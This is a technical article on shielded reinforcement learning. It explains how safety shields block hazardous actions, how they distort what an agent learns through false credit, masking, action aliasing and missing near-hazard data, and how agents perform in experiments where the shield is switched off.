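# Whether Agents Learn to Avoid Hazards from Near-Misses in Training

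## Hazards, shields and near-misses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Developers have used the method to build Go-playing programs and robot controllers, and they now also use it to train language models. In some settings, the agent's errors can break something or hurt someone. A common remedy is a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. An agent behind a good shield trains without accidents, but because it never experiences one, it may not learn to avoid danger by itself.

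### The learning loop

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a warehouse many times a day. It can take a 12-step route along the edge of a loading dock, with a drop on one side, or an 18-step route that stays well clear of the edge. At each step the robot observes its *state*, such as its position and speed, and picks an *action*, such as moving forward or turning. The action leads to a new state and a *reward*. The reward is −1 for every step, so that quick trips score better, and −100 for going over the edge, which ends the trip. Each trip is an *episode*. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, usually a neural network, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

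Many methods do this by estimating *value*, the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. Q-learning, one of the oldest of them, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, γ (between 0 and 1) discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. If the robot turns towards the drop and falls, r is −100. With α at 0.5, a single fall changes an estimate of 0 to −50. In this simple form, the rule corrects only the entry for the action the robot has just taken.

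Under these rewards, the better route depends on how slippery the floor is. If the short route passes ten spots beside the edge and the robot has a 1% chance of sliding over at each, it falls on nearly 10% of trips. It then loses about 22 points on average by the short route and 18 by the long one, so an agent that maximises reward takes the long one. If the chance of a slide is only 0.1%, the short route loses it about 13 points. The same agent then drives past the drop every time and falls about once in a hundred trips. A high reward therefore doesn't prove that an agent is safe, even if it has learned its task perfectly.

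### Violations and near-misses

A *hazard* is a state that the designers want the agent never to enter, such as the bottom of the drop or a collision with a person. A *violation* is an actual entry into a hazard or breach of a stated rule. The danger usually begins before the violation. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) call a state dangerous if the environment can cause a violation from there whatever the agent does. For example, a robot may be so fast and so near the edge that it will go over if the floor is wet. That state is dangerous, even though the robot may still stop in time if the floor is dry.

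A *near-miss* is an episode that comes close to a violation but does not include one. The term has much the same meaning in workplace safety. For a learning agent, though, a near-miss can carry a lot of information or almost none, depending on what prevented the violation.

If a robot's wheel hangs over the edge for a moment before the tyre grips, the robot may have avoided a fall by luck. The reward for that step is −1, the same as for any other step, so the trip counts as quick and successful. If anything, this gives the learner reason to raise its estimate of the short route's value. The learner gets evidence of the risk only when other trips end in a fall at the same spot, or when the designers add a signal for closeness to the edge.

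The robot may also have saved itself by steering away after a slide. The episode then includes a state near the edge and an action that led out of it, which is useful if the robot gets there again. It is less clear that the robot will learn to keep its distance, since these rewards penalize a recovery only for the extra step or two it takes.

In the remaining case, an operator or a shield applies the brake. The robot then experiences the result of braking, and the episode doesn't show where its own steering command would have taken it. Each such override is an *intervention*. Unless the designers attach a negative reward to it (an *intervention penalty*), nothing in the reward marks the command as a mistake.

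### How a shield works

A shield needs a safety rule and a model of the part of the world the rule applies to. It uses the model to predict the consequences of each action and allows only actions that follow the rule. The model can be much simpler than the world. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out that a delivery drone's model can leave out the temperature and even the destination, because neither affects whether the drone hits a building.

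Shielding came from the verification of computer systems, where Bloem and others proposed in 2015 to attach a shield to a running system to correct its outputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues placed a shield between a learning agent and its environment. They illustrated why prediction matters with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related scheme.

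Working backwards from the hazards, the computation marks every hazard, then every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state whatever the agent does. It repeats this second step until it finds no new states. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. Alshiekh and colleagues applied this method to a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

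That method assumes the worst about the environment, and in many settings the worst case would rule out every action. A probabilistic shield instead tolerates some risk. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the probability that each action leads to a violation within the next k steps, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold relative to the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action it can take.

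The agent's route can depend on how much risk the shield tolerates. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues ran a simulation similar to the warehouse example, in which a delivery drone had to cross a grid of buildings. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk, it still flew between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. With a shield that tolerated no risk, it flew all the way round the buildings and got a lower final reward. The agent learned faster and received more reward with the two looser shields than with the strict shield or no shield.

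Shields also differ in how they intervene, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort the field by this difference in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They define a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the shield has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot is about to steer 30 degrees towards the drop, but the shield has verified only angles up to 10 degrees.

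- *Masking* removes the unverified angles before the choice. The robot picks from what remains, and 30 degrees is never on offer.
- *Replacement* lets the robot propose 30 degrees and then executes something else, either a random verified action or the output of a backup controller, such as a full stop.
- *Projection* executes the verified action closest to the proposal. It minimises dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1, which here gives 10 degrees.

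Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible one for a short list of commands such as "open valve" and "close valve". The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues used a refined form of replacement, in which the agent could submit a ranked list of actions and the shield executed the first safe one.

Designers must also decide what the learner records after the shield overrides an action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options: the agent's proposed action, the proposed action with an intervention penalty, the action the shield executed, or both the penalized proposal and the executed action. This choice determines which action gets credit for the reward.

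### Four conditions and one test

Alshiekh and colleagues wrote that if the learner credits an unsafe proposal with the reward that the shield's substitute earned, "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and the shield has to stay on after training. They noted that penalties do not guarantee this learning either, since unsafe actions might still be part of the final policy. An experiment can measure how often this happens in practice if it varies the shield separately in training and in testing.

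| | Shield on in the test | Shield off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Shield on in training** | Performance of agent and shield together | What the agent learned behind the shield |
| **Shield off in training** | Effect of adding a shield only at deployment | Ordinary reinforcement learning, the baseline |

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) centred their study on this comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run-time assurance is the aerospace engineers' name for a shield that modifies actions. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each set-up because a single run can be misleading, and tested each finished policy 100 times, both with the shield and without it. They call an agent dependent on the shield if its return and success rate drop significantly when the shield is off.

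Only the right-hand column of the table can show that the agent itself avoids hazards. With a perfect shield on, a policy that steers for the drop at every step and a policy that keeps well clear of it both have zero violations. Counting interventions separates the two to some extent, but an overcautious shield also overrides safe actions. The count also doesn't show where the robot would have been five steps after its first bad move, whereas the *unshielded test* does. The bottom right cell is necessary too, because a violation rate of 5% could be good on a dangerous task and poor on an easy one.

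A low violation rate alone doesn't show that an agent has learned to avoid hazards, since a robot that never leaves its charging station would also have one. *Learned avoidance* therefore means a low violation rate in an unshielded test, on a task that the agent still performs, and an experiment has to report both task success and violations. Task success alone isn't enough either, because an agent can perform reasonably well without avoiding hazards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unshielded agent in a slippery grid world with lava tiles settled at a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

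Hamilton and colleagues tested agents that had trained behind a shield without an intervention penalty, both with the shield on and with it off. In a simulated two-dimensional docking task, where a spacecraft must come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 metres per second, the agents succeeded in 92% of tests with the shield on and 34% with it off. On a simpler task, keeping a pendulum upright, the agents succeeded every time in both conditions. Both groups would have looked competent if tested only with the shield on.

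### Why designers want to know

The first question is whether a shield during training stops the agent from learning to avoid danger on its own. The second is whether an agent that meets near-misses in training learns to avoid hazards in a way that carries over to settings or hazards it never trained on, which is called *transfer*. Neither question would matter much in practice if a shield were easy to build and run, accurate and always available.

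Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues note that the computation a shield needs to check every combination of state and action in advance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They instead run the checks while the agent is operating, but they cannot put an upper limit on how long a check takes. The agent may reach its next decision before the shield has finished, so this method suits agents that can wait, such as warehouse robots, but generally not aircraft.

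Shields can also forbid too much. Krasowski and colleagues treat it as a basic property of the method that a shield can verify only a subset of the safe actions. A sound shield may therefore reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one. The gap between verified and safe actions is widest when the shield has little information. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns its model during training. The first version of this shield took effect after 1,000 episodes and classified every action as unsafe, and the agent's reward dropped before it recovered. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield added only at deployment can also reduce performance, because it may force the agent into behaviour that is safe but well short of the best available.

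Errors in the model are worse because they can lead the shield to approve unsafe actions. A shield guarantees safety only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate. If the warehouse map puts the edge of the dock half a metre too far out, the shield will approve the step that takes the robot over the real edge. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues give the related case of a vision system that misclassifies an object, against which a shield offers no protection. An agent that had itself learned to avoid hazards would provide a second line of defence, but only if it had learned this from something other than the same faulty model.

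Finally, the shield may be absent in deployment. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes either keeping the shield as a monitor while the agent operates or discarding it once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Discarding it is reasonable only if the policy avoids hazards unaided. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to its method. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) instead tries to produce policies that can run without a filter. On its hardest task, with three agents, four obstacles and only local observations, a standard learning algorithm without the paper's remedy produced a policy that collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed.

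## What a shield removes from the learner's experience

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* attributes the 98.3% collision rate to two effects of the filter. The filter hides the penalties for unsafe actions, so the learner overvalues those actions. It also keeps near-collision states out of the training data, so the policy gets no practice in them. The first effect is already visible in a single learning update.

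### One update at a junction

Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a junction between a detour and a shortcut, and this time there is no penalty per step. The detour is safe and gives a reward of 10 two steps later. The shortcut goes over the edge of the loading dock and gives an immediate penalty of 100. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the detour has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 at the junction, and the shortcut has a value of −100.

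Without a shield, the robot has to fall to learn this. Repeated falls bring the shortcut's value close to −100. *Softmax*, a common rule for turning values into choices, picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the trained robot takes the shortcut with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷.

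Now add a shield that replaces the shortcut with the detour. The robot proposes the shortcut, the shield executes the detour, and the robot arrives in the detour's corridor, where the coming reward is worth 9. Under the simplest bookkeeping, which Krasowski and colleagues call *naive*, the learner credits the action it proposed:

Q(junction, shortcut) ← Q(junction, shortcut) + 0.5 [ 0 + 0.9 × 9 − Q(junction, shortcut) ]

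The update pulls the shortcut's value towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same target as for the detour. After enough visits both actions have a value of 8.1, and softmax gives each a probability of one half. Once the shield is removed, the robot drives off the dock on about half of its visits to the junction.

While the shield is on, proposing the shortcut leads to a reward of 10, so 8.1 is the correct value and more training won't change it. But 8.1 overestimates what the shortcut is worth without the shield, and this error spreads to earlier states because Q-learning builds each state's value from the values of the states that follow. The learner values the junction at 8.1, while an unshielded robot that picks at random there would average −45.95. If another route bypassed the junction and was worth 7, these values would give the robot no reason to take it.

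*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that *on-policy* algorithms have to store the proposed action because they learn only from actions that the current policy chose. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from other actions, so the designer can store the executed action instead. The ranked lists that Alshiekh and colleagues proposed can increase the false credit. If the agent submits three actions and all three are unsafe, the learner can make four updates in one step, three of which may assign the substitute's reward to an unsafe action.

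### Values that no update reaches

If the learner credits the executed action, the false credit disappears, because it correctly records that the robot took the detour and earned the detour's reward. But it records nothing about the shortcut, so the shortcut's value stays where it started. Masking also leaves that value unchanged, since the robot can't propose the shortcut in the first place. What happens after the shield is removed then depends on the initial value the programmer chose for the shortcut before training. In each row below, the detour's value is 8.1.

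| Training | Value of the shortcut | Chance of taking it with the shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | −100 | about 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Shield, proposed action credited | 8.1 | 50% |
| Shield, executed action credited or shortcut masked, values start at 0 | 0 | 0.03% |
| The same, but values start at 10 | 10 | 87% |

The 0.03% comes entirely from the size of the detour's reward, so it isn't evidence that the robot learned to avoid the drop. If the detour's reward were 1 instead of 10, its value would be 0.81 and the robot would take the shortcut 31% of the time. Under the earlier warehouse rewards, with −1 for every step, the safe route has a value of about −18. The dangerous action keeps its initial value of 0, which is higher than the value of any real route, so the robot would take it almost every time. Some programmers also set initial values high on purpose so that an agent tries everything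 once.

Masking needs one more change to the update rule. Krasowski and colleagues describe a masked version of Q-learning that takes the maximum over only the verified next actions. If the programmer leaves the maximum over all actions and values start at 10, the shortcut keeps its initial value because the agent never takes it. The update then uses that value, which gives the state before the junction a value of 9 instead of the correct 7.29.

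Many current algorithms store a score for each action rather than choosing actions by their values. They turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and adjust the scores along a *gradient*, the direction that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a score of 1.0 and so a probability of 25%. When the agent picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient is +0.75 for that action and −0.25 for each of the others. Rewarding one action therefore lowers the scores of the others, even those the agent has never tried.

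Then they mask the third action by replacing its score with a huge negative number. The other three now have a probability of 33% each, and the gradient becomes 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so updates no longer change the masked action's score. At the warehouse junction, the mask leaves only the detour, with a probability of 1, so its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. If each state has its own scores, the robot can pass the junction thousands of times without learning anything there. When the mask is removed, the robot takes the shortcut half the time, the same 50% as before, even though no update has given the shortcut false credit.

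Agents with these gaps in their experience perform worse without protection. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, their agents' returns fell. Könighofer and colleagues found that agents playing the game Snake with an online shield failed to learn the safety constraints if they got no feedback on blocked actions.

A neural network uses the same weights to score actions in every state, so an update in one state also changes the scores in others, even for actions the agent has never tried. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses a harmful case of this in training without a mask. When the learner makes an action less likely in states where the rules forbid it, the change spreads through features that the states share, and valid actions become exponentially less likely in states the agent hasn't visited yet. For a shielded robot, this spread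 could raise or lower the score of a dangerous action. If turning left is safe and earns a high reward at a hundred other junctions, the network will probably give it a high score at the dangerous one too. If the robot has learned elsewhere that narrow passages are slow, it may avoid the shortcut for a reason unrelated to the drop.

### Action aliasing

When actions are continuous, as for a robot that steers by angle, a shield often projects each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. With a limit of 10 degrees, proposals of 11, 30 and 80 degrees all result in a turn of 10 degrees. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing* and prove that it occurs for any convex set of safe actions, meaning a set without dents or holes. All unsafe actions that lie straight out from a point on the set's boundary project to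 that point, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward.

To see what this does to learning, take an *actor-critic* algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy π, with parameters θ, and the critic estimates the value q(x, u) of taking action u in state x. If the actor outputs one definite action per state, its gradient is the average of a product:

∇θ J = E [ ∇θ π(x) · ∇u q(x, u) ]

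J is the expected return. The factor ∇θ π(x) describes how the action changes with the parameters, and ∇u q(x, u) describes how the predicted return changes with the action. Beyond 10 degrees every proposal has the same return, so an accurate critic has zero slope there. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. Suppose sharper turns are better up to the limit. One gradient update moves the policy from 6 degrees to 9, and the next overshoots to 14. The slope at 14 degrees is zero, so the reward for that state does not move the policy back.

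The designer can treat the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy, and aliasing appears at a different step of the calculation in each case.

If the shield is part of the environment, the learning algorithm does not change. The actor outputs 30 degrees, the environment changes this to 10, and the critic must learn the effect from data. The critic also estimates values for unsafe proposals, but these estimates stay the same as a proposal moves further outside the safe range.

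If the shield belongs to the policy, it becomes the last layer of the actor's network. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and its estimates have no meaning outside the safe set. To update the actor, the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection Φ, which adds a factor to the chain rule:

∇θ π_safe(x) = ∇u Φ(x, u) · ∇θ π(x)

For the steering limit, Φ(u) is the smaller of u and 10. Its derivative is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so the gradient vanishes again, this time because of the projection. With several action dimensions, only part of the gradient vanishes. If the robot also chooses its speed and only the steering is over its limit, ∇u Φ is a matrix with a 1 for speed and a 0 for steering, so the robot can keep improving its speed but not its steering. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits apply at once, the gradient vanishes in both directions.

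Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same best achievable return, so the choice between them affects only how well the agent learns. The zero in the projection is exact and affects every update there. The critic is a network's estimate, so it is only approximately flat, and the slopes left by its errors can move a policy back towards the safe set. A perfect critic would make the problem worse because it would lack these slopes.

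An experiment with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, illustrates this. The drone was held in one fixed state while the policy took 50 update steps. Without a shield, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With the shield in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action that would have been suboptimal even after projection. With the shield in the policy, it also missed the best action.

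They then trained agents on four tasks. With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, the environment version clearly outperformed the policy version on the quadrotor, navigation and energy-management tasks, where several runs of the policy version failed to converge. The policy version did slightly better on the pendulum task. With A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution and whose critic values only states, the two versions make identical updates, and their results matched. These comparisons measure return, so they show how aliasing slows learning of the task, but not how many violations agents would commit without the shield.

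With either design, the learner gets no data on what a 30-degree turn would do. Some algorithms make this worse by searching for the action with the highest estimated value. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* gives this as the reason for its choice of learning method. Soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm behind the 98.3%, maximises the critic's estimate over arbitrary proposals, including unsafe ones that the filter has always corrected. The paper instead uses implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only actions that the robots executed.

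### The coverage gap

Better records of the agent's actions can't supply data on states it never visited. During training, the agent visits the states that it and the shield reach together. Without the shield, the policy may reach states that are missing from the training data, which is called the *coverage gap*. In the robot-team study, a learner that used only executed actions still collided in 8.0% of episodes when run without the filter.

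Suppose the warehouse shield always kept the robot at least 50 centimetres from the edge during training. If the policy steers slightly too far towards the drop in an unshielded run, the shield is no longer there to correct it. The robot ends up 45 centimetres from the edge, where the network has no training examples and can only extrapolate. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* proves a version of this for its robots, whose unfiltered path departs from the filtered one only where the policy's own action breaks one of the filter's constraints. A policy that always agreed with the filter would never leave the training states, but one disagreement is enough to take it outside them, where further disagreements are more likely.

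Most of the theory about such errors comes from imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's recorded actions. Like a shielded agent's data, these recordings contain few states that required recovery. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small deviation takes the learner to a state the expert rarely visited, where the policy is less accurate, so the next deviation is larger. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) adds that a small error in an action can cause a disproportionately large change in the next state, and that random disturbances push the policy further off course.

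If the policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step and is lost for the rest of the episode after the first one, it spends an average of about 4.9 steps lost in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the length therefore nearly quadruples the time lost. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) treats this quadratic growth as a barrier that a learner can overcome if it knows how the environment moves from state to state. A shield contains a model of these transitions, but in the set-ups above the learner gets only the shield's decisions.

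Error can also grow much faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) argues that in some natural and apparently harmless tasks, the worst-case error in deployment exceeds the error on the expert's own states by a factor exponential in the length of the episode. For example, if the robot's steering in unfamiliar states widens its offset by 10% at every step, an offset of 2 centimetres becomes 35 centimetres after 30 steps. A robot whose physics tends to bring it back on course would do better than these worst cases.

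The robot-team paper's bound on the probability of a collision holds only if the data that taught the policy its safe actions cover the states the policy visits once deployed. Specifically, there must be a constant C such that, for every set of states, the deployed policy's probability of being in that set is at most C times the set's share of the data. The bound is proportional to C. If the policy spends 1% of its time within half a metre of the edge and such states make up 0.01% of the data, C is at least 100 and the bound is at least 100 times looser than with perfectly matched data. If the data contain no such states, no C is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

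A shielded reinforcement learner has an advantage over a pure imitator because it has tried its own actions, including bad ones, everywhere the shield allowed. It lacks experience only beyond the shield's boundary, and a shield that tolerates some risk moves this boundary closer to the hazard. Krasowski and colleagues note that a shield that uses projection makes the agent explore the edge of the safe set far more than its interior, because it moves every unsafe proposed action to that edge. The robot gets a great deal of data on the last permitted angle and none on the next one. A shield that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones spreads the data evenly over the safe set.

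Some designers deliberately widen the gap. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also use the filter to choose starting states, redrawing any start from which it can't guarantee safety. This saves training time but removes episodes that would have begun in danger. The standard remedy from imitation learning is DAgger, short for data aggregation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the policy visited, and retrains on the enlarged data. It doesn't fit easily with a shield, which prevents the visits near the hazard that DAgger would need.

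### What the learner gains

A learner without a shield also misses much of its environment because it keeps crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) measured this with policies that act at random, as an untrained agent does. In a maze of traps where the agent is unsure of its position, an unshielded random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average. The shielded policy could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, which matters because an agent can learn the way to the exit only from episodes that reach it.

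Carr and colleagues explain the advantage with an example environment that has three regions. Region A is a harmless dead end, region B always leads to the goal, and region C usually leads to the goal but carries a small risk of a violation. An agent that starts by choosing at random spends only a third of its episodes in B. If the route through C is shorter, its reward affects the agent's estimates sooner, and C may look like the best choice for a long time. Their shield requires the agent to avoid hazards and keep the goal reachable, so it blocks A and C, and every episode goes through B. The agent learns the task sooner but never gets any evidence that C is risky.

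Punishment can also stop exploration altogether. In another of their tasks, an agent has to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots, with a reward of 1,000 for arrival, −1,000 for capture and −1 per step. The unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols could not reach. It averaged −100, the total penalty for waiting through a 100-step episode, while the best possible policy earned 991. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same behaviour on a simulated frozen lake, where each move succeeds 95% of the time and the reward is −1 for falling into a hole and 1 for reaching the goal. Over five training runs, the shielded agents learned to finish the task, while the unshielded agents stayed near the start and did not explore the area around the holes. Such an unshielded agent also has a coverage gap, because it has almost no experience of the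 places where avoidance would be difficult.

A shield or mask helps more when it removes more useless actions. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, where an agent must choose which unit to command. A random choice picks a valid unit 12.5% of the time on a map of 4 by 4 squares and 0.34% of the time on a map of 24 by 24. Agents with a mask earned the full return of 40 on every map size. Agents penalized for invalid actions did so only on the smallest map, with the right size of penalty, and earned at most 1 on the three larger ones. On the largest map, the masked agents found their first reward after 0.07% of the training time and the penalized agents after 1.4% to 1.9%. An invalid command in this game only wastes a turn, so the result is about the effort of searching and does not involve danger.

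Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested filtering on a drone, in simulation and on a real quadrotor, and found that it made training more efficient there too, but they warn that the agent may come to depend on the filter. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same trade-off more favourably. In its task with a pursuing adversary, the shield lets the agent learn the task instead of discovering how to avoid capture by trial and error. This is an advantage if the shield stays on, but if it is removed, the agent has missed the training time it would have spent learning avoidance.

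The gain also depends on the task. In Evade, where the agent must reach a door before a faster robot does, a random policy reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. The agents Carr and colleagues trained improved only marginally there, because the shield rarely had anything to block and does not steer an agent towards its goal. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state of the environment, one of their algorithms quickly learned the optimal policy in all six tasks, even without a shield.

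An agent trained with a shield can retain what it learned about the task after the shield is removed. Carr and colleagues' agents still earned more reward than agents that had never had a shield, even when the shield was switched off suddenly, though they still had to unlearn unsafe actions.

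## Experiments that switch the shield off

In Snake, Könighofer and colleagues found that agents trained behind a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one, the opposite of what Carr and colleagues found. Hamilton and colleagues found that some agents needed their shield and others didn't. All three experiments date from 2022, but Carr and colleagues kept training their agents after removing the shield, while the other two groups tested fixed policies.

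### A game of Snake

In the two-player version of Snake, each player steers a snake through corridors and collects apples of its own colour. A player wins by collecting all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, and trained for 270,000 steps against an opponent that already knew how to play.

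The shield acted at crossings, where the snake chooses its next corridor. It blocked a corridor if entering it carried more than a 1% risk of a collision within the next 15 steps, assuming the snake then played as safely as possible. If every corridor was riskier than that, the shield allowed only the safest. Könighofer and colleagues compared training without a shield, with this shield, and with two shields that also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every corridor they blocked, including corridors it had not tried to enter. One of these two kept the 1% threshold and the other raised it to 50%.

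The main test used a reckless agent, which received 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. It could gain points by cutting off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Wins lost without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
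| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Shield and penalty, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield and penalty, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

The four agents perform similarly with the shield on, but with it off, the agent trained without a shield moves from third place to first by a wide margin. The last column roughly measures how much each agent depends on the shield. A shielded snake never lost by colliding, only because its opponent finished its apples first, so most of the wins an agent loses when the shield is removed are probably games in which it crashed. Those wins make up about 4% of games for the never-shielded agent and 21% for the agent trained with a plain shield.

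Over 1,000 games, luck can shift a 70% win rate by about 3 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the 17-point gap between the first two agents. Luck in training is harder to rule out because Könighofer and colleagues do not report how many agents they trained in each condition. But they paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 unshielded games, and the never-shielded agents also learned to avoid violations better in those games.

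The strict penalty recovered 78 of the 172 wins that separate the plain-shield agent from the never-shielded one, and the loose penalty recovered 43. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early. A never-shielded snake loses 100 points when it crashes, whereas a penalized snake loses them at a crossing, for a choice that might lead to a crash many steps later. This could make it harder for the agent to learn what the actual danger is.

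The size of the penalty may add to the problem. A never-shielded agent loses about 2 points on average in a corridor with a 2% collision risk, because it loses 100 points in one game out of 50. Under the strict shield, the penalty for that corridor is the full 100 points, the same as for a corridor where a crash is certain. The agent therefore gets no information about which blocked corridors are worth the risk, and the reckless agent has to take some risks to cut off its opponent.

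The results for a second, more conservative agent fit this explanation. It earned 30 points per apple and nothing for cutting off the other snake, so it had little reason to go near its opponent. The strict penalty significantly reduced this agent's violations in unshielded games, although the never-shielded agent still had fewer. The 50% threshold was no better than giving no feedback. The two agents played on different maps, so the difference in their rewards may not be the only cause of their different results.

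Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs one after training. An earlier experiment of theirs could not have shown this because the shield stayed on during the test. In that experiment, a simpler Q-learning agent trained with a shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one.

### A spacecraft and four shields

Hamilton and colleagues had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe training methods and found that the comparisons were often unfair. Sometimes only the safe method got easier starting positions or carefully tuned settings. In other cases, the ordinary learner had to continue after a crash and learn to recover from it. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. In their own study, they therefore gave agents with and without a shield the same starting conditions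 and settings.

Agents sometimes become dependent on a shield, according to a study of 88 set-ups across the pendulum task and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. The agents learned with either proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy, or soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy.

They also compared four shields, which combine two design choices. A *simplex* shield lets the agent's commands through until the craft is about to leave the safe region, then switches to a backup controller. An *active set-invariance filter* (ASIF) makes the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe. Either type can be *explicit*, using a safe region that the designers define in advance, or *implicit*, simulating the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the craft safe.

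In the docking tasks, the shields mainly enforce a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches its target, from 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. The table gives results for the PPO agents in two-dimensional docking. Each success rate is an average over 1,000 tests, and the violation counts are averages per unshielded test.

| Shield in training | Intervention penalty | Success, shield on | Success, shield off | Violations, shield off |
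|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Implicit simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit ASIF | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Explicit ASIF | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Implicit ASIF | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit ASIF | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

The agents in the first row could dock with the shield off, but they averaged 155 violations in tests that lasted about 230 steps. Docking success alone would wrongly suggest that they no longer needed the shield. Only the agents in the second row showed learned avoidance, with 89% success and about one violation per test.

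The shields did not cause all these violations, because agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty had almost as many, between 126 and 144 per test. Those agents docked in only 20% to 47% of tests. Their training reward covered progress towards the target, docking, crashing, leaving the area and running out of time or fuel. It did not penalize speeding on the way, so agents would not have received a speeding penalty even without a shield.

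When Hamilton and colleagues penalized speeding and used no shield, the agents docked in 68% to 93% of tests, with about one violation per test. They consider this the most effective set-up overall, but they think a shield with an intervention penalty is the best choice if training itself has to be safe.

The shields did affect whether the agents could dock without them. Agents trained with the explicit ASIF shield and no penalty docked in 96% of tests with the shield on, but it corrected them on 288 of 327 steps. With the shield off, their tests ended after 137 steps on average, usually in failure. This is consistent with agents rushing towards the target and relying on the shield to brake.

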